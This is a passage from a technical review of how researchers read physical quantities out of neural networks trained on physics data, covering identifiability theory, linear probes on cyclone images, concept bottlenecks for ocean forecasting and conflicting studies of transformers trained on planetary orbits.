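Labels can do similar work if they mark conditions under which the latents' distributions change. Suppose that under condition u each latent sᵢ has a log-density of the form bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵤᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ) plus a constant, where only λ and the constant depend on the condition. The log-density of the data also contains a term for the stretching done by f, which is hard to handle because f is unknown. But f is the same under every condition, so subtracting the log-density under a reference condition 0 removes this term along with the bᵢ:

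log pᵤ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ (λᵤᵢ − λ₀ᵢ) qᵢ(sᵢ) + constant

The data determine the left side, so any other model that fits the data must give the same sums. If there are more conditions than latents, and the conditions differ enough, these equations imply that the other model's q functions are linear mixtures of the true ones. Linear independent component analysis can then separate the mixtures. In the simplest models, qᵢ is the square of the latent, so the latent's sign remains unknown.

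Interventions are a third source of information. If an experimenter changes one latent at a time, a false coordinate that blends two latents shifts in response to either. Researchers in causal representation learning have proved many identifiability theorems that use interventions. However, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) note in *From Observation to Insight* that the methods have succeeded mostly on synthetic benchmarks.

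A researcher can also restrict the mixing function f, for example by letting each latent affect only a few of the observed variables. But too strong a restriction can rule out nonlinear mixing. If f has to preserve all lengths and angles locally, for instance, it can only be a rotation or reflection plus a shift.

Physics data meet these assumptions only in part. Data on fluids, weather and planets come as time series, but the theorems that use time structure require latents that evolve independently, and the wind and pressure in a storm affect each other. Each collision at a collider is a separate draw, so collision data have no useful time structure and Darmois's construction applies.

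Collider simulations provide many labels that could serve as conditions, such as the 200 jet classes in *Predict before you train*. But heavier jets tend to be wider even within a class, so mass and width are not independent there, and the theorem does not apply to that pair. If it recovered anything, it would be some independent combination of the two that is not a standard physical quantity.

Interventions are easy in a simulator but limited at a real collider, where a physicist can choose the beam energy but not the mass of the top quark. The basic theorems also assume that the observations completely determine the latents, which is false whenever a neutrino escapes the detector. These assumptions are therefore easiest to satisfy in simulation, but simulated data identify the simulator's latents, which may differ from those in nature.

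### Testing for a linear match with the physical state

Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, set a more modest standard that researchers can test on an existing model. They do not require each latent to match one physical variable. Their requirement, structural isomorphism, is that the representation z be a linear function of the physical state y, apart from a small error:

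z = Ay + ε(y)

The matrix A must preserve all information about y and be the same in every regime, such as weak and strong storms. The error must be small on average and vary slowly as y changes. Both networks in the two-latent example would meet these conditions, because the conditions allow linear mixing.

Since A loses no information, there is a matrix L that undoes it, and applying L to the representation gives Lz = y + Lε. Yao and colleagues derive three necessary conditions from this. The first, static fidelity, is that a linear readout recovers the state. The second, dynamic coherence, is that the same readout maps the change in z over time to the change in y. The third, manifold consistency, is that the recovered quantities obey the physical relations that link them. A model that fails any of these conditions is not structurally isomorphic to the system, but a model that meets all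 three may still not be isomorphic. For example, a representation that also encodes the texture of the clouds could pass every linear readout test, although the definition would count the texture as error.

Under these conditions, if someone sets the physical system to a new state and lets it run for a time t, the error in the decoded path is at most ε_stat + ε_dyn·t, where ε_stat is the error in static fidelity and ε_dyn is the error in dynamic coherence. For example, with invented errors of 2 hectopascals (hPa) and 0.5 hPa per hour, the pressure read from the representation could be wrong by up to 8 hPa after 12 hours.

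To test models against these conditions, the team built TC-Bench, a dataset of infrared satellite images of 2,601 tropical cyclones from 1980 to 2024, with records of each storm's central pressure and wind speed. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and the team counts storms below 980 hPa as intense. They froze general vision models such as DINOv3 and CLIP and fitted linear probes to predict the pressure. They put all images of each storm in either the training set or the test set, never both. They also balanced the numbers of moderate and intense storms so that the more common moderate ones would not dominate the score.

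Every family of models did worse on intense storms, and more flexible probes did not remove the gap. A small neural network probing DINOv3's representation had an error of 0.38 for moderate storms and 0.47 for intense ones. These errors are in units of the overall spread in pressure, so always guessing the average would score about 1. Dynamic coherence also broke down, with error rising sharply below 920 hPa.

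For the third condition, the team used the fact that the Earth's rotation deflects air less near the equator, so a storm there needs stronger winds than one at higher latitude to sustain the same central pressure. The difference in wind speed recovered from the representations was off by about 20% for moderate storms and 55% for intense ones.

The team traced the failure to the geometry of DINOv3's representation. They measured the effective number of directions in which it varies among storms of similar pressure as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. This number is 10 for ten directions with equal variance and about 1 when a single direction dominates. It fell by about 60% in intense storms, so physically different storms ended up close together in the representation. An ordinary out-of-distribution test had missed the problem. The probe did well when the team fitted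 it on the records of all weather agencies but one and tested it on the agency left out.

To test whether strong storms simply look alike, Yao and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the images. Its error on intense storms was 0.4, lower than the errors of the linear probes on the still-image models, which is good evidence that those models discard information the images contain. The evidence against video models is weaker. The error for one of them, V-JEPA2, rose from 0.24 on moderate storms to 0.33 on intense ones, which is still no worse than the small network's error. This comparison is rough because V-JEPA2 takes several frames as input and the team scaled the two errors differently.

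None of these models was built for physics, so the result is only weak evidence about a model trained on atmospheric data. But it shows that a model can be accurate on average and succeed on data from a new source even though its representation fails for the most dangerous storms.

### Narrow bottlenecks and built-in conservation laws

Researchers can also design a network so that its latents must take on a particular meaning. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) does this with SciNet, which is modelled on a physicist who reduces observations to a few parameters and answers questions from those alone. Its encoder compresses the observations into a few latents, and its decoder receives those latents and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time. Training penalises wrong answers and, with an adjustable weight, statistical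 dependence between the latents.

Given 50 positions of a damped pendulum, SciNet with three latents had a typical error below 2% of the starting amplitude. One latent followed the damping and another the stiffness of the spring, both almost linearly, while the third stayed nearly constant. In a simulated collision of two bodies, a single latent followed the total angular momentum, and the prediction error was below 4% of the orbit's radius. With measurements of qubits, the error dropped once the network had two latents for one qubit and six for two qubits, which are the numbers of parameters that quantum mechanics requires.

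The number of latents is a more reliable finding than their physical meaning. Iten and colleagues proved that a network with a smooth decoder needs at least as many latents as there are independent quantities that matter for the questions it is asked. Smoothly mixing the latents does not change this number. However, the penalty on dependence between latents separates physical quantities only if they vary independently in the training data. The team sampled the pendulum's damping and stiffness independently, but in nature the relevant quantities are often correlated.

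SciNet's model of planetary motion shows that a bottleneck may not determine which physical quantities the latents represent. Iten and colleagues gave SciNet the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and required each latent to change by a constant amount per time step. The two latents were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun. The review *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) reports a prediction error below 0.4%, but it isn't quite right in describing the latents as the angles themselves. The constraint doesn't single out the angles, because their linear combinations also change at a constant rate. For example, Earth advances by about 0.99 degrees a day and Mars by 0.52, so their sum advances by 1.51.

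Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, dropped this constraint and let a network learn a differential equation for the latents. Two latents were again enough, and they were linear combinations of the same angles, changing at constant rates. A general differential equation would also have allowed nonlinear functions of the angles, so training seems to have favoured a simple solution even without the constraint, but no theorem guarantees this for other systems.

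The approach limits accuracy as well as scope. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that SciNet does not yet match methods adapted to particular systems. Two or three latents are also far too few to describe a collision with dozens of particles, and a bottleneck with hundreds of latents would no longer be easy to interpret.

A stricter design guarantees a conservation law. For a mechanical system with position q and momentum p, the network outputs a single number H(q, p), and the program computes the motion from its slopes:

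dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate of change of H is then (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0, whatever the weights are. H therefore stays constant, as energy does in an isolated system, apart from rounding and step-size errors. SciNet, by contrast, learned the conservation of angular momentum from data, and only approximately.

The guarantee limits which systems the network can model. In SciNet's pendulum data, even the weakest damping shrinks the swing to 29% of its original size in five seconds, and the energy to about 8%. A network of the strict kind could not reproduce this motion with any weights. The guarantee also does not establish which physical quantity each latent represents. A network that has to learn position q and momentum p from raw data can replace them with p and −q without changing the form of the equations. Energy would still stay constant, but the latent that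 a physicist took for the position would be the momentum.

### Formulas and named concepts

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. To distil a trained network, researchers record one of its latents or outputs for many inputs, then search for a formula that fits those values. The SINDy method starts from a list of candidate terms and keeps as few as it needs to fit the data. For a 1 kg mass on a spring with a spring constant of 5 and a damping factor of 0.5, the candidates for the acceleration might be 1, x, v, x², xv and v². A successful search keeps two of them and returns −5x − 0.5v. If the real friction depended on a term missing from the list, the search could only approximate it.

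Many formulas can fit the same data, just as many sets of latents can. For example, the force that pulls a swinging pendulum back is proportional to the sine of its angle. Up to 0.5 radians, the formula x − x³/6 differs from sin x by less than 0.0003, so distinguishing them would take very precise data. At 3 radians, sin x is 0.14, but x − x³/6 is −1.5. Symbolic regression chooses among such formulas by favoring simple ones, but the simplest formula that fits in the training range can still fail outside it.

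Posner and colleagues observe that the method has succeeded mainly on isolated systems whose equations physicists already knew. It also needs suitable variables from the start, and finding them is the identifiability problem. Iten and colleagues suggest using the method later, to find the formula that links a latent variable to the quantity physicists suspect it represents.

A concept bottleneck assigns the meanings by training. The network first predicts a set of named quantities, the concepts, and then combines them into its answer, usually with a linear formula. Suri, Ringel and Sonnewald (2026), in *OceanCBM*, built such a network to forecast the heat in the upper layer of the North Atlantic one month ahead, because a build-up of heat there often precedes a marine heatwave. Four of its intermediate maps stand for physical processes:

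- the exchange of heat as the layer deepens
- the change in the current with depth, called vertical shear
- the water's resistance to mixing
- the rate at which the layer's depth changes

A fifth map, the free concept, has no prescribed meaning. The training loss is λ × (error in the concepts) + (1 − λ) × (error in the forecast), where λ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during training, so the network learns the concepts first.

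The bottleneck barely reduced forecast accuracy, measured as the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the normal for the month. OceanCBM scored 0.912 to 0.921 depending on the season, and the same network without a bottleneck scored 0.913 to 0.922. The concepts were less accurate than the forecasts. In summer, the correlation reached 0.77 for heat exchange and 0.81 for resistance to mixing, while vertical shear scored only 0.58 to 0.67 across the seasons. A correlation of 0.6 means that the map accounts for 36% of the variation in the real shear. The label "vertical shear" therefore describes the map only partly, and the rest of the map could carry any information that helps the forecast.

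A second comparison suggests that this happens. When the team removed the free concept, the forecasts were just as good, but the correlation for shear fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Suri and colleagues conclude that the free concept absorbs variation that would otherwise end up in the shear map.

The free concept brings back the problem of the two latents, however. If s is the shear map, f the free map and w₁ and w₂ their weights, then for any number c

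w₁s + w₂f = (w₁ − c·w₂)s + w₂(f + c·s)

so the network can give shear nearly any weight and correct for it in the free map. The weights did vary across five training runs that differed only in their random starting points, though less than in the versions without the free concept or without the bottleneck. Suri and colleagues take the variation as a sign that their list of concepts is incomplete and that researchers should train several copies. Even with a complete list, the free map would leave the weights undetermined. A physicist who wants to know how much shear contributed to a heatwave should not read the answer from one network's weights.

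Concept bottlenecks also require researchers to choose the concepts and compute them for the training data. That was feasible for one ocean and one forecast. It would be harder for a backbone meant for many tasks, because each task may need different concepts.

### Interpreting the model or the world

Posner and colleagues argue that interpretability research, however successful, studies the wrong object for scientific discovery. It describes the model, which may have learned to predict the data without learning the mechanisms that produce them. Tools applied to a trained network can find only the structure that training happened to create.

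The cited evidence comes from several fields. In protein language models, researchers have found internal features that match known biological structures such as binding sites. In single-cell models, the internal patterns reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. Those models also do no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene. The starkest case is a network that predicts planetary orbits accurately without having learned Newton's mechanics.

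One proposal is that researchers should encourage explanatory structure during training, using a design called a mechanistic world model. It has a set of variables, a library of mechanisms that describe how certain types of variable affect others, and a record of which mechanisms act on which variables in each system. The same mechanism for the pull of a spring, for example, should apply to a pendulum and a vibrating molecule. Training would minimise the sum of the prediction error across all systems and two penalties, one on the complexity of the variables and mechanisms and one that favours reusing mechanisms across systems.

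The argument fits well with the impossibility theorem, which Schölkopf also helped to prove. If data alone cannot select the right latents, a bias toward simple, reusable mechanisms is a reasonable way to select them, but it is still an assumption about nature. Under the theorem, the method's bias must match the process that generated the data, and a penalty in the training loss cannot ensure that.

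The evidence is also mixed, since the protein models developed recognisable biological features without any such penalty. Posner and colleagues concede that larger predictive models might acquire explanatory structure through scale alone. They add that nobody has built a complete mechanistic world model, and that no existing theory of identifiability covers all the parts of one.

Physicists looking for new physics have reason to be wary of such designs, because constraints taken from known physics can exclude it. Before 1957, most physicists assumed that the laws of nature are the same in a mirror. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then found that cobalt nuclei emit more electrons against the direction of their spin than along it. A network with mirror symmetry built in would have predicted equal numbers in both directions, however much data it was trained on. Iten and colleagues kept prior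 assumptions in SciNet to a minimum for this kind of reason. Suri and colleagues likewise warn that networks trained to obey known equations can be too rigid for conditions outside the historical record.

Posner and colleagues can reply that simplicity and reuse do not commit a network to any particular law. This weakens the objection to their design but does not fully answer it. A penalty on complexity can still remove a small real effect, because the extra term needed to represent it improves the predictions only slightly.

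A wrong constraint does less damage if the network can depart from it. In the 1920s, the electrons from beta decay seemed to carry away less energy than the nuclei had lost, and Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli kept the law and proposed that an unseen particle, later called the neutrino, carried the missing energy. A network that had to balance the energy of the visible particles could not have fitted those data. An additional latent for missing energy would have allowed it to fit them, and the values of that latent would have been a clue to the neutrino.

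OceanCBM's free concept offers this kind of freedom, but Suri and colleagues leave its physical interpretation open. Researchers could also train one network with the constraint and another without it, then look for cases where only the unconstrained network predicts well. Such cases might reveal new physics, or the unconstrained network might have learned a quirk of the detector. Physicists would need a second detector or an independent measurement to tell which.

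## Reading known laws out of trained models: the orbit and fluid experiments

Before physicists look for unknown laws inside a trained model, they can check whether they can find a known one. Planetary motion suits this test well. Kepler described the orbits accurately as ellipses, but Newton's law of gravity explained them and also applied to other problems. A network trained on orbits might predict positions very well without containing anything like Newton's law. Two groups have tested this on nearly the same network and reached opposite conclusions.

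In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The model had 109 million parameters. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, wrote each system as a sequence of positions, and trained the network to predict the next position from all the earlier ones. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position at one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps ahead.

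### The inductive bias probe

Many functions fit any small set of examples, so a learning method has to favour some over others. This preference is its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour functions of the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Their inductive bias probe tests this by fine-tuning the network on many small, artificial tasks and checking how it extrapolates.

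The simplest version uses a marker that moves left or right along a line of five positions. The state is the marker's current position. From the first position, "right, right, left" and "right" both lead to the second, so the two sequences share a state. The team labels each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, and records the copy's predictions for other sequences. After repeating this with 100 random labellings, they calculate two scores:

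respecting states = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A network that always outputs 1 respects states perfectly but does not distinguish them at all, so both scores are needed. The team rescales them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

All the networks in this test predicted legal moves without error, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

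The team also tested networks trained on the board game Othello, where the state is the board. The transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its two scores were 0.70 and 0.62. It was worse at distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves, scoring 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards that allow different moves. Pretraining rewards a network only for predicting the next move, so it does little to make the network separate boards with the same next moves.

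However, pretraining can be useful even when the score is low. An Othello transformer without any pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, at least as good as the pretrained one on both measures. But when the team trained both networks to tell which player had more tiles on the board, the pretrained one was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

The state of a planetary system is continuous, so the orbit version compares how similar the predictions are. The team created 100 datasets of 100 examples, with labels given by a different linear function of the state in each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset D and applied all the copies to the same new inputs. If m_D(x) is a copy's prediction for input x, the similarity of two inputs is

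I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

A value near zero means that the copies consistently treat the two inputs alike. The team calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer's similarities did not match the oracle's, as they would have if it extrapolated from the Newtonian state. Its predictions were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

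### Five force laws from one network

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. They began with the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The transformer predicted the force at the other points poorly.

For a larger test, they used the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. They also supplied the force at two moments in each of 1,000 test systems. The masses in a system do not change, so the force there is k/r², where r is the distance and k is a constant. One known force determines k. The team then used symbolic regression on each of five random samples of 1,000 network predictions to search for a formula linking them to r, the planet's mass m₁ and the star's mass m₂.

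| Sample | Force law recovered, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of the five formulas contains an inverse square, and three do not contain the distance. The second formula is almost constant, giving about 0.54 for all the simulated planets, because they have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

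The task was feasible, since symbolic regression returned Newton's law for all five samples when the team applied it to the predictions of another oracle. This oracle finds the two most similar states with known forces and averages those forces.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If its predictions follow no simple formula, symbolic regression will probably return a different poor approximation for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that the fine-tuned predictions do not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network contains several laws of its own.

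### PhyIP: reading the network without changing it

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning overwrites the very knowledge it is meant to measure. Their alternative, PhyIP, short for non-invasive physical probe, has four steps:

1. Freeze the pretrained network and record its representation h(t) at one layer.
2. Fit a linear probe that predicts a physical quantity s at the next time step, with the same weights at all times.
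3. Test the probe on simulations outside the range covered in training, for example with other star masses.
4. Use symbolic regression to find a formula for the probe's output, and test that formula on the same simulations.

The probe must keep the same weights at every time step, because a probe with new weights at each step could track a complicated quantity by itself, whatever the network had learned.

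The team supports the method with a bound on the probe's error. Suppose the network predicts the next state by adding an update to the current state x, and this update is roughly a linear function Jh of the representation. The quantity s = Φ(x) changes by roughly its slope, ∇Φ(x), times the true change in state, Δx. A fixed probe can't adjust to a slope that varies from state to state, so it has to use an average slope μ. Its error is then

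(μ − ∇Φ)·Jh + ∇Φ·(Jh − Δx) − R

where R is what the slope misses when the state changes by a finite step. Squaring and averaging gives

average squared probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

The first term contains ε, the error of the network's own predictions. In the second term, K measures how quickly the slope of Φ can change, and Var(x) measures how widely the states vary. The third term shrinks rapidly as the time step Δt gets shorter. The theory does not give values for the constants C₁ and C₂.

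The second term matters for gravity, for example, because the slope of 1/r² changes with distance. The slope is −2/r³, which is −2 at a distance of 1 and −0.25 at a distance of 2, so any average slope is wrong at one distance or both. For a quantity that depends linearly on the state, K is zero and the term disappears.

The bound is less useful as a test than Internò and colleagues suggest. They say the probe fails if the network predicts badly, but an upper limit on the error can't show this. It only guarantees a small error when all its terms are small. The derivation also assumes that Jh is about as accurate as the network's actual update. The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues has no such update, because it chooses among coordinate bins instead of adding to the current position.

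### The orbit comparison

Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and used 50 test sets outside the training range to compare ways of predicting the force.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| PhyIP | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Separate linear probe for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
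| Small neural network as the probe | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The force is therefore much easier to read from the frozen network than from the raw positions, and full fine-tuning nearly eliminates the correlation. On the real solar system, the fine-tuned network's correlation for Jupiter was about −0.9. PhyIP was more reliable, but its correlation dropped to about 0.4 for Venus and its error was about 70% for Uranus.

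The team compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The weights in the deeper layers had shifted by about 10%. In those layers, a measure of similarity between the old and new representations, which is 1 when their geometry is the same, fell below 0.2. Among the most altered neurons, the best correlation with a planet's speed or distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the best correlation with mass hardly changed. The team attributes this to narrow data. Every star in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass, so the network could reduce its error on those examples without preserving knowledge that applies more widely.

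This is evidence of damage, but the team's term "erasure" is too strong. The correlation for the best single neuron dropped by 0.15, which leaves much of it in place, and the information could also have spread over several neurons.

Damage to the deeper layers does not explain the whole difference between the methods either, because fine-tuning only the last layer leaves the rest of the network intact and still gave a correlation of just 0.65. PhyIP reads the tenth of the network's twelve blocks, where the force is easiest to recover, whereas a fine-tuned network has to produce its answer at the end. The team chose that block by comparing results on the 50 test sets, so PhyIP's 0.91 is probably slightly too high.

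### Three simulated fluids

The same team applied PhyIP to networks that predict how simulated fluids change over time. The simulations covered a turbulent layer of gas that cools by radiation, the outer part of a red supergiant star, and a supernova. The team tried to recover the fluid's total internal energy. The probe estimated the energy in each grid cell from the representation at that cell, and a program added up the estimates.

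| Simulation | Network's own prediction error | PhyIP error | Error after full fine-tuning | Formula from PhyIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent layer | 0.20 | 36.9% | 41.2% | 1.48P |
| Red supergiant | 0.02 | 18.2% | 21.1% | 1.45P + 0.42ρv² |
| Supernova | 0.30 to 0.40 | 140.4% | 18.3% | 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2) |

P is the pressure, ρ the density and v the gas's speed toward or away from the star's centre. For the first two simulations, the table gives the results for the network from which PhyIP recovered energy best.

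The supernova result is the strongest evidence against using fine-tuning to measure what a network learned in pretraining. The pretrained networks predicted the explosion badly, and PhyIP found almost no trace of the energy in them, yet full fine-tuning cut the error from 140% to 18%. Someone who saw only the 18% might credit pretraining with information that the network learned from the energy labels. The fine-tuned result is uncertain, because its reported spread is as large as the error itself, but the general point holds. To find out what pretraining contributed, researchers need to fine-tune an untrained copy on the same labels, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello.

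In the other two simulations, fine-tuning gave errors only three to four percentage points above PhyIP's. In the turbulent-layer simulation, fine-tuning just the last layer gave an error of 32.5%, lower than PhyIP's. Fine-tuning therefore does not always cause the large loss seen in the orbit experiment.

The recovered energy formulas are also less impressive than they look. For the ideal gas in the turbulent layer, internal energy is exactly 1.5 times the pressure summed over the volume. Pressure is one of the network's inputs, and the network must predict it at the next time step, so we would expect the representation to contain it. The factor of about 1.5 came from the energy labels used to fit the probe.

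Internò and colleagues compared PhyIP with a linear formula applied to the raw inputs, which had an error of 58.5%. But that formula had a separate weight for every field in every grid cell, about 65,000 in all, which the team fitted from nine simulations, whereas PhyIP uses the same few weights in every cell. A raw-input formula with shared weights would need only one weight, 1.5 for pressure, to give the current energy exactly.

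The extra term for the red supergiant is harder to interpret. The team treats 0.42ρv² as a correction for the energy of convection and points out that it has the right units, but the search already penalised formulas with inconsistent units. The energy of the gas's bulk motion is also not part of its internal energy, so the probe may be using the speed as a stand-in for something else that varies with it.

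The red supergiant results also show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a readable representation. One network, a Fourier neural operator, had a prediction error of 0.05, but PhyIP's error on it was 95%. A U-Net, which processes the fluid at several resolutions, had a larger prediction error, 0.09, but PhyIP's error on it was only 26%. This doesn't contradict the bound, since its constants can differ between networks. But from a failed probe alone, a physicist can't tell whether the network lacks the quantity or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

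### Has the probe learned the answer itself?

Like fine-tuning, a probe learns from labels, so it too can succeed by learning the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to detect this in language models. One of their probes predicted a word's part of speech from the model's representation. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. The model can't have learned these labels in pretraining, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's label.

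A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the neural network, so the neural network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a basic check on probes.

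To adapt the control to physics, one could divide the plane into small regions and assign each a random force. If a probe learned those forces nearly as well as the real ones, we could infer little about the network from the probe's success with gravity.

Another control replaces the trained network with an untrained one. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, did this for a network that predicts video of a swinging pendulum. The method searches the representation for a quantity that stays constant during each swing but differs between swings, without using energy labels. In three trained networks, the quantity it found correlated with the pendulum's energy at 0.967 to 0.975. But in six networks with random weights, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91, and four of the six passed the 0.7 threshold that Bao took from earlier work.

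This happens because energy is essentially the only quantity that stays constant in a frictionless pendulum. Any representation that preserves the angle and speed contains enough information to reconstruct the energy. Bao therefore also trained networks on a pendulum with friction, which has no such constant. The correlation with energy there was at most 0.09, so the method does not find energy in every system.

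Researchers also need to check that a probe could succeed if the information were there. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) does this by applying the same kinds of probe to the true mechanical state, alongside a test with shuffled labels. The choice of baseline also matters. In this study, always naming the most common of four contact quadrants was right 40.1% of the time, whereas guessing evenly among them would be right 25% of the time.

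Internò and colleagues do not report results for random labels or an untrained transformer. Random labels may matter less here, because their probe is linear and they tested it on new conditions. The untrained transformer is the more serious omission, because even with random weights, a transformer combines positions in nonlinear ways, which could make the force easier to read than from the raw inputs. Some of the improvement from 0.45 to 0.91 might therefore not come from training. Bao's search allowed more complicated formulas than a linear probe does, so the pendulum result doesn't show how large this effect would be for orbits.

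### How far the two orbit results conflict

Vafa and colleagues test how a network learns a new task, while Internò and colleagues test what it already encodes. A frozen network could contain a good linear approximation to the force even if fine-tuning fails to build on it, so both sets of results can be correct.

Which one matters depends on how physicists use the model. Developers of jet models usually fine-tune the backbone, so how it adapts directly affects their results. A physicist who wants to find structure in a pretrained network should examine it before fine-tuning it.

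The criticism that the fine-tuning data were too narrow applies to only part of the original study. The eight planets of the solar system share one star, which may help explain the poor force predictions there. But Vafa and colleagues obtained the five force laws from simulated systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The formula that Internò and colleagues present as the product of fine-tuning is the first of those five, so a single star mass can't explain it.

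The replication may also have used an unusually high learning rate for fine-tuning, which can do more damage to a pretrained network. Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001, while Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 for their solar system test and chose 0.0002. Repeating the comparison at several rates would show how much of the damage comes from the learning rate.

The claim that PhyIP recovered Newton's law is also too strong. Its best formula is 0.1/r² plus a sine term, which the team labels as residual noise without specifying what is inside the sine. If r is in astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun), the inverse-square term is 0.1 at the Earth's distance and 0.001 at ten times that distance. A sine can be as large as 1, so the sine term could be much larger than the inverse-square term. The inverse-square term also leaves out both masses, although Newton's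 force is proportional to each of them.

A simpler formula from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), increases with distance, which would mean that gravity strengthens as a planet moves away. The team also fitted the probe to forces calculated from Newton's law, so any accurate probe would give values that fall roughly as 1/r². The correlation of 0.91 is better evidence than the formula, but it supports only the conclusion that a linear probe can recover an approximate force from the frozen transformer. Without an untrained control, it is unclear how much of that comes from pretraining.

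### Training choices that change the result

Both teams studied a transformer that receives coordinates as bins and predicts each position from a long history. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed these features of the training and obtained a much more accurate representation of the force.

Each bin begins with its own random list of numbers, so before training the network has no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues first examined the bins in the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. A linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its list with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions inaccurately will have difficulty computing distances, and therefore forces.

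In experiments on simple waves, the unexplained share of the coordinate's variance, 1 − R², was roughly 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^(1.33) for D training examples and V bins. Halving the number of bins reduces this share by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 2.2 for doubling the data. But fewer bins make the predictions coarser, so the team gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.

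But this caused small errors to accumulate when the network used its own predictions as inputs, until planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training solved this by teaching the network to continue from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the networks that used bins.

The last change was to the number of past positions the network could use. With 100, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. With only two, it recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

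A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. For small time steps, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration. The network already has the two positions on the right, so the acceleration is all it has to work out. With a long history, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve instead.

This approach works because every planet in the team's data orbits the same star. Two positions are enough to calculate how fast a planet is moving, but not the mass of its star. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varies, so a network would need at least a third position to determine the acceleration.

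The Newtonian network also made worse predictions, because the other network fits an ellipse to many points, which is less sensitive to noise. A developer who compared only prediction accuracy would therefore choose the network with the less accurate force. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would cope better with situations far from its training data.

Researchers can also put known physics directly into the training. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the coordinate bins and trained transformers almost the same size as the original on 100,000 single-planet systems. In one version, an extra head predicted the planet's angular momentum, and a tenth of its error was added to the training loss. This improved the predicted orbits, even though the network does not use the extra head to generate them. The team warns, however,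 that better readouts of physical quantities do not automatically make long predictions more reliable. *The Objective Decides* (2026) likewise treats whether a conserved quantity can be decoded and whether the model uses it as separate questions.

Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks to predict forces from 25 labelled points per orbit. They had pretrained some of these networks with an additional task that links the representations of the same planet at successive moments. The additional task helped networks learn forces in some comparisons, and some of the gains in predicting the force's direction carried over to orbits with different shapes and star masses. How well a network learns forces in fine-tuning therefore depends partly on its pretraining, so the poor result from one orbit transformer does not show what others can learn.

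## Sparse dictionaries applied to fluid and weather models

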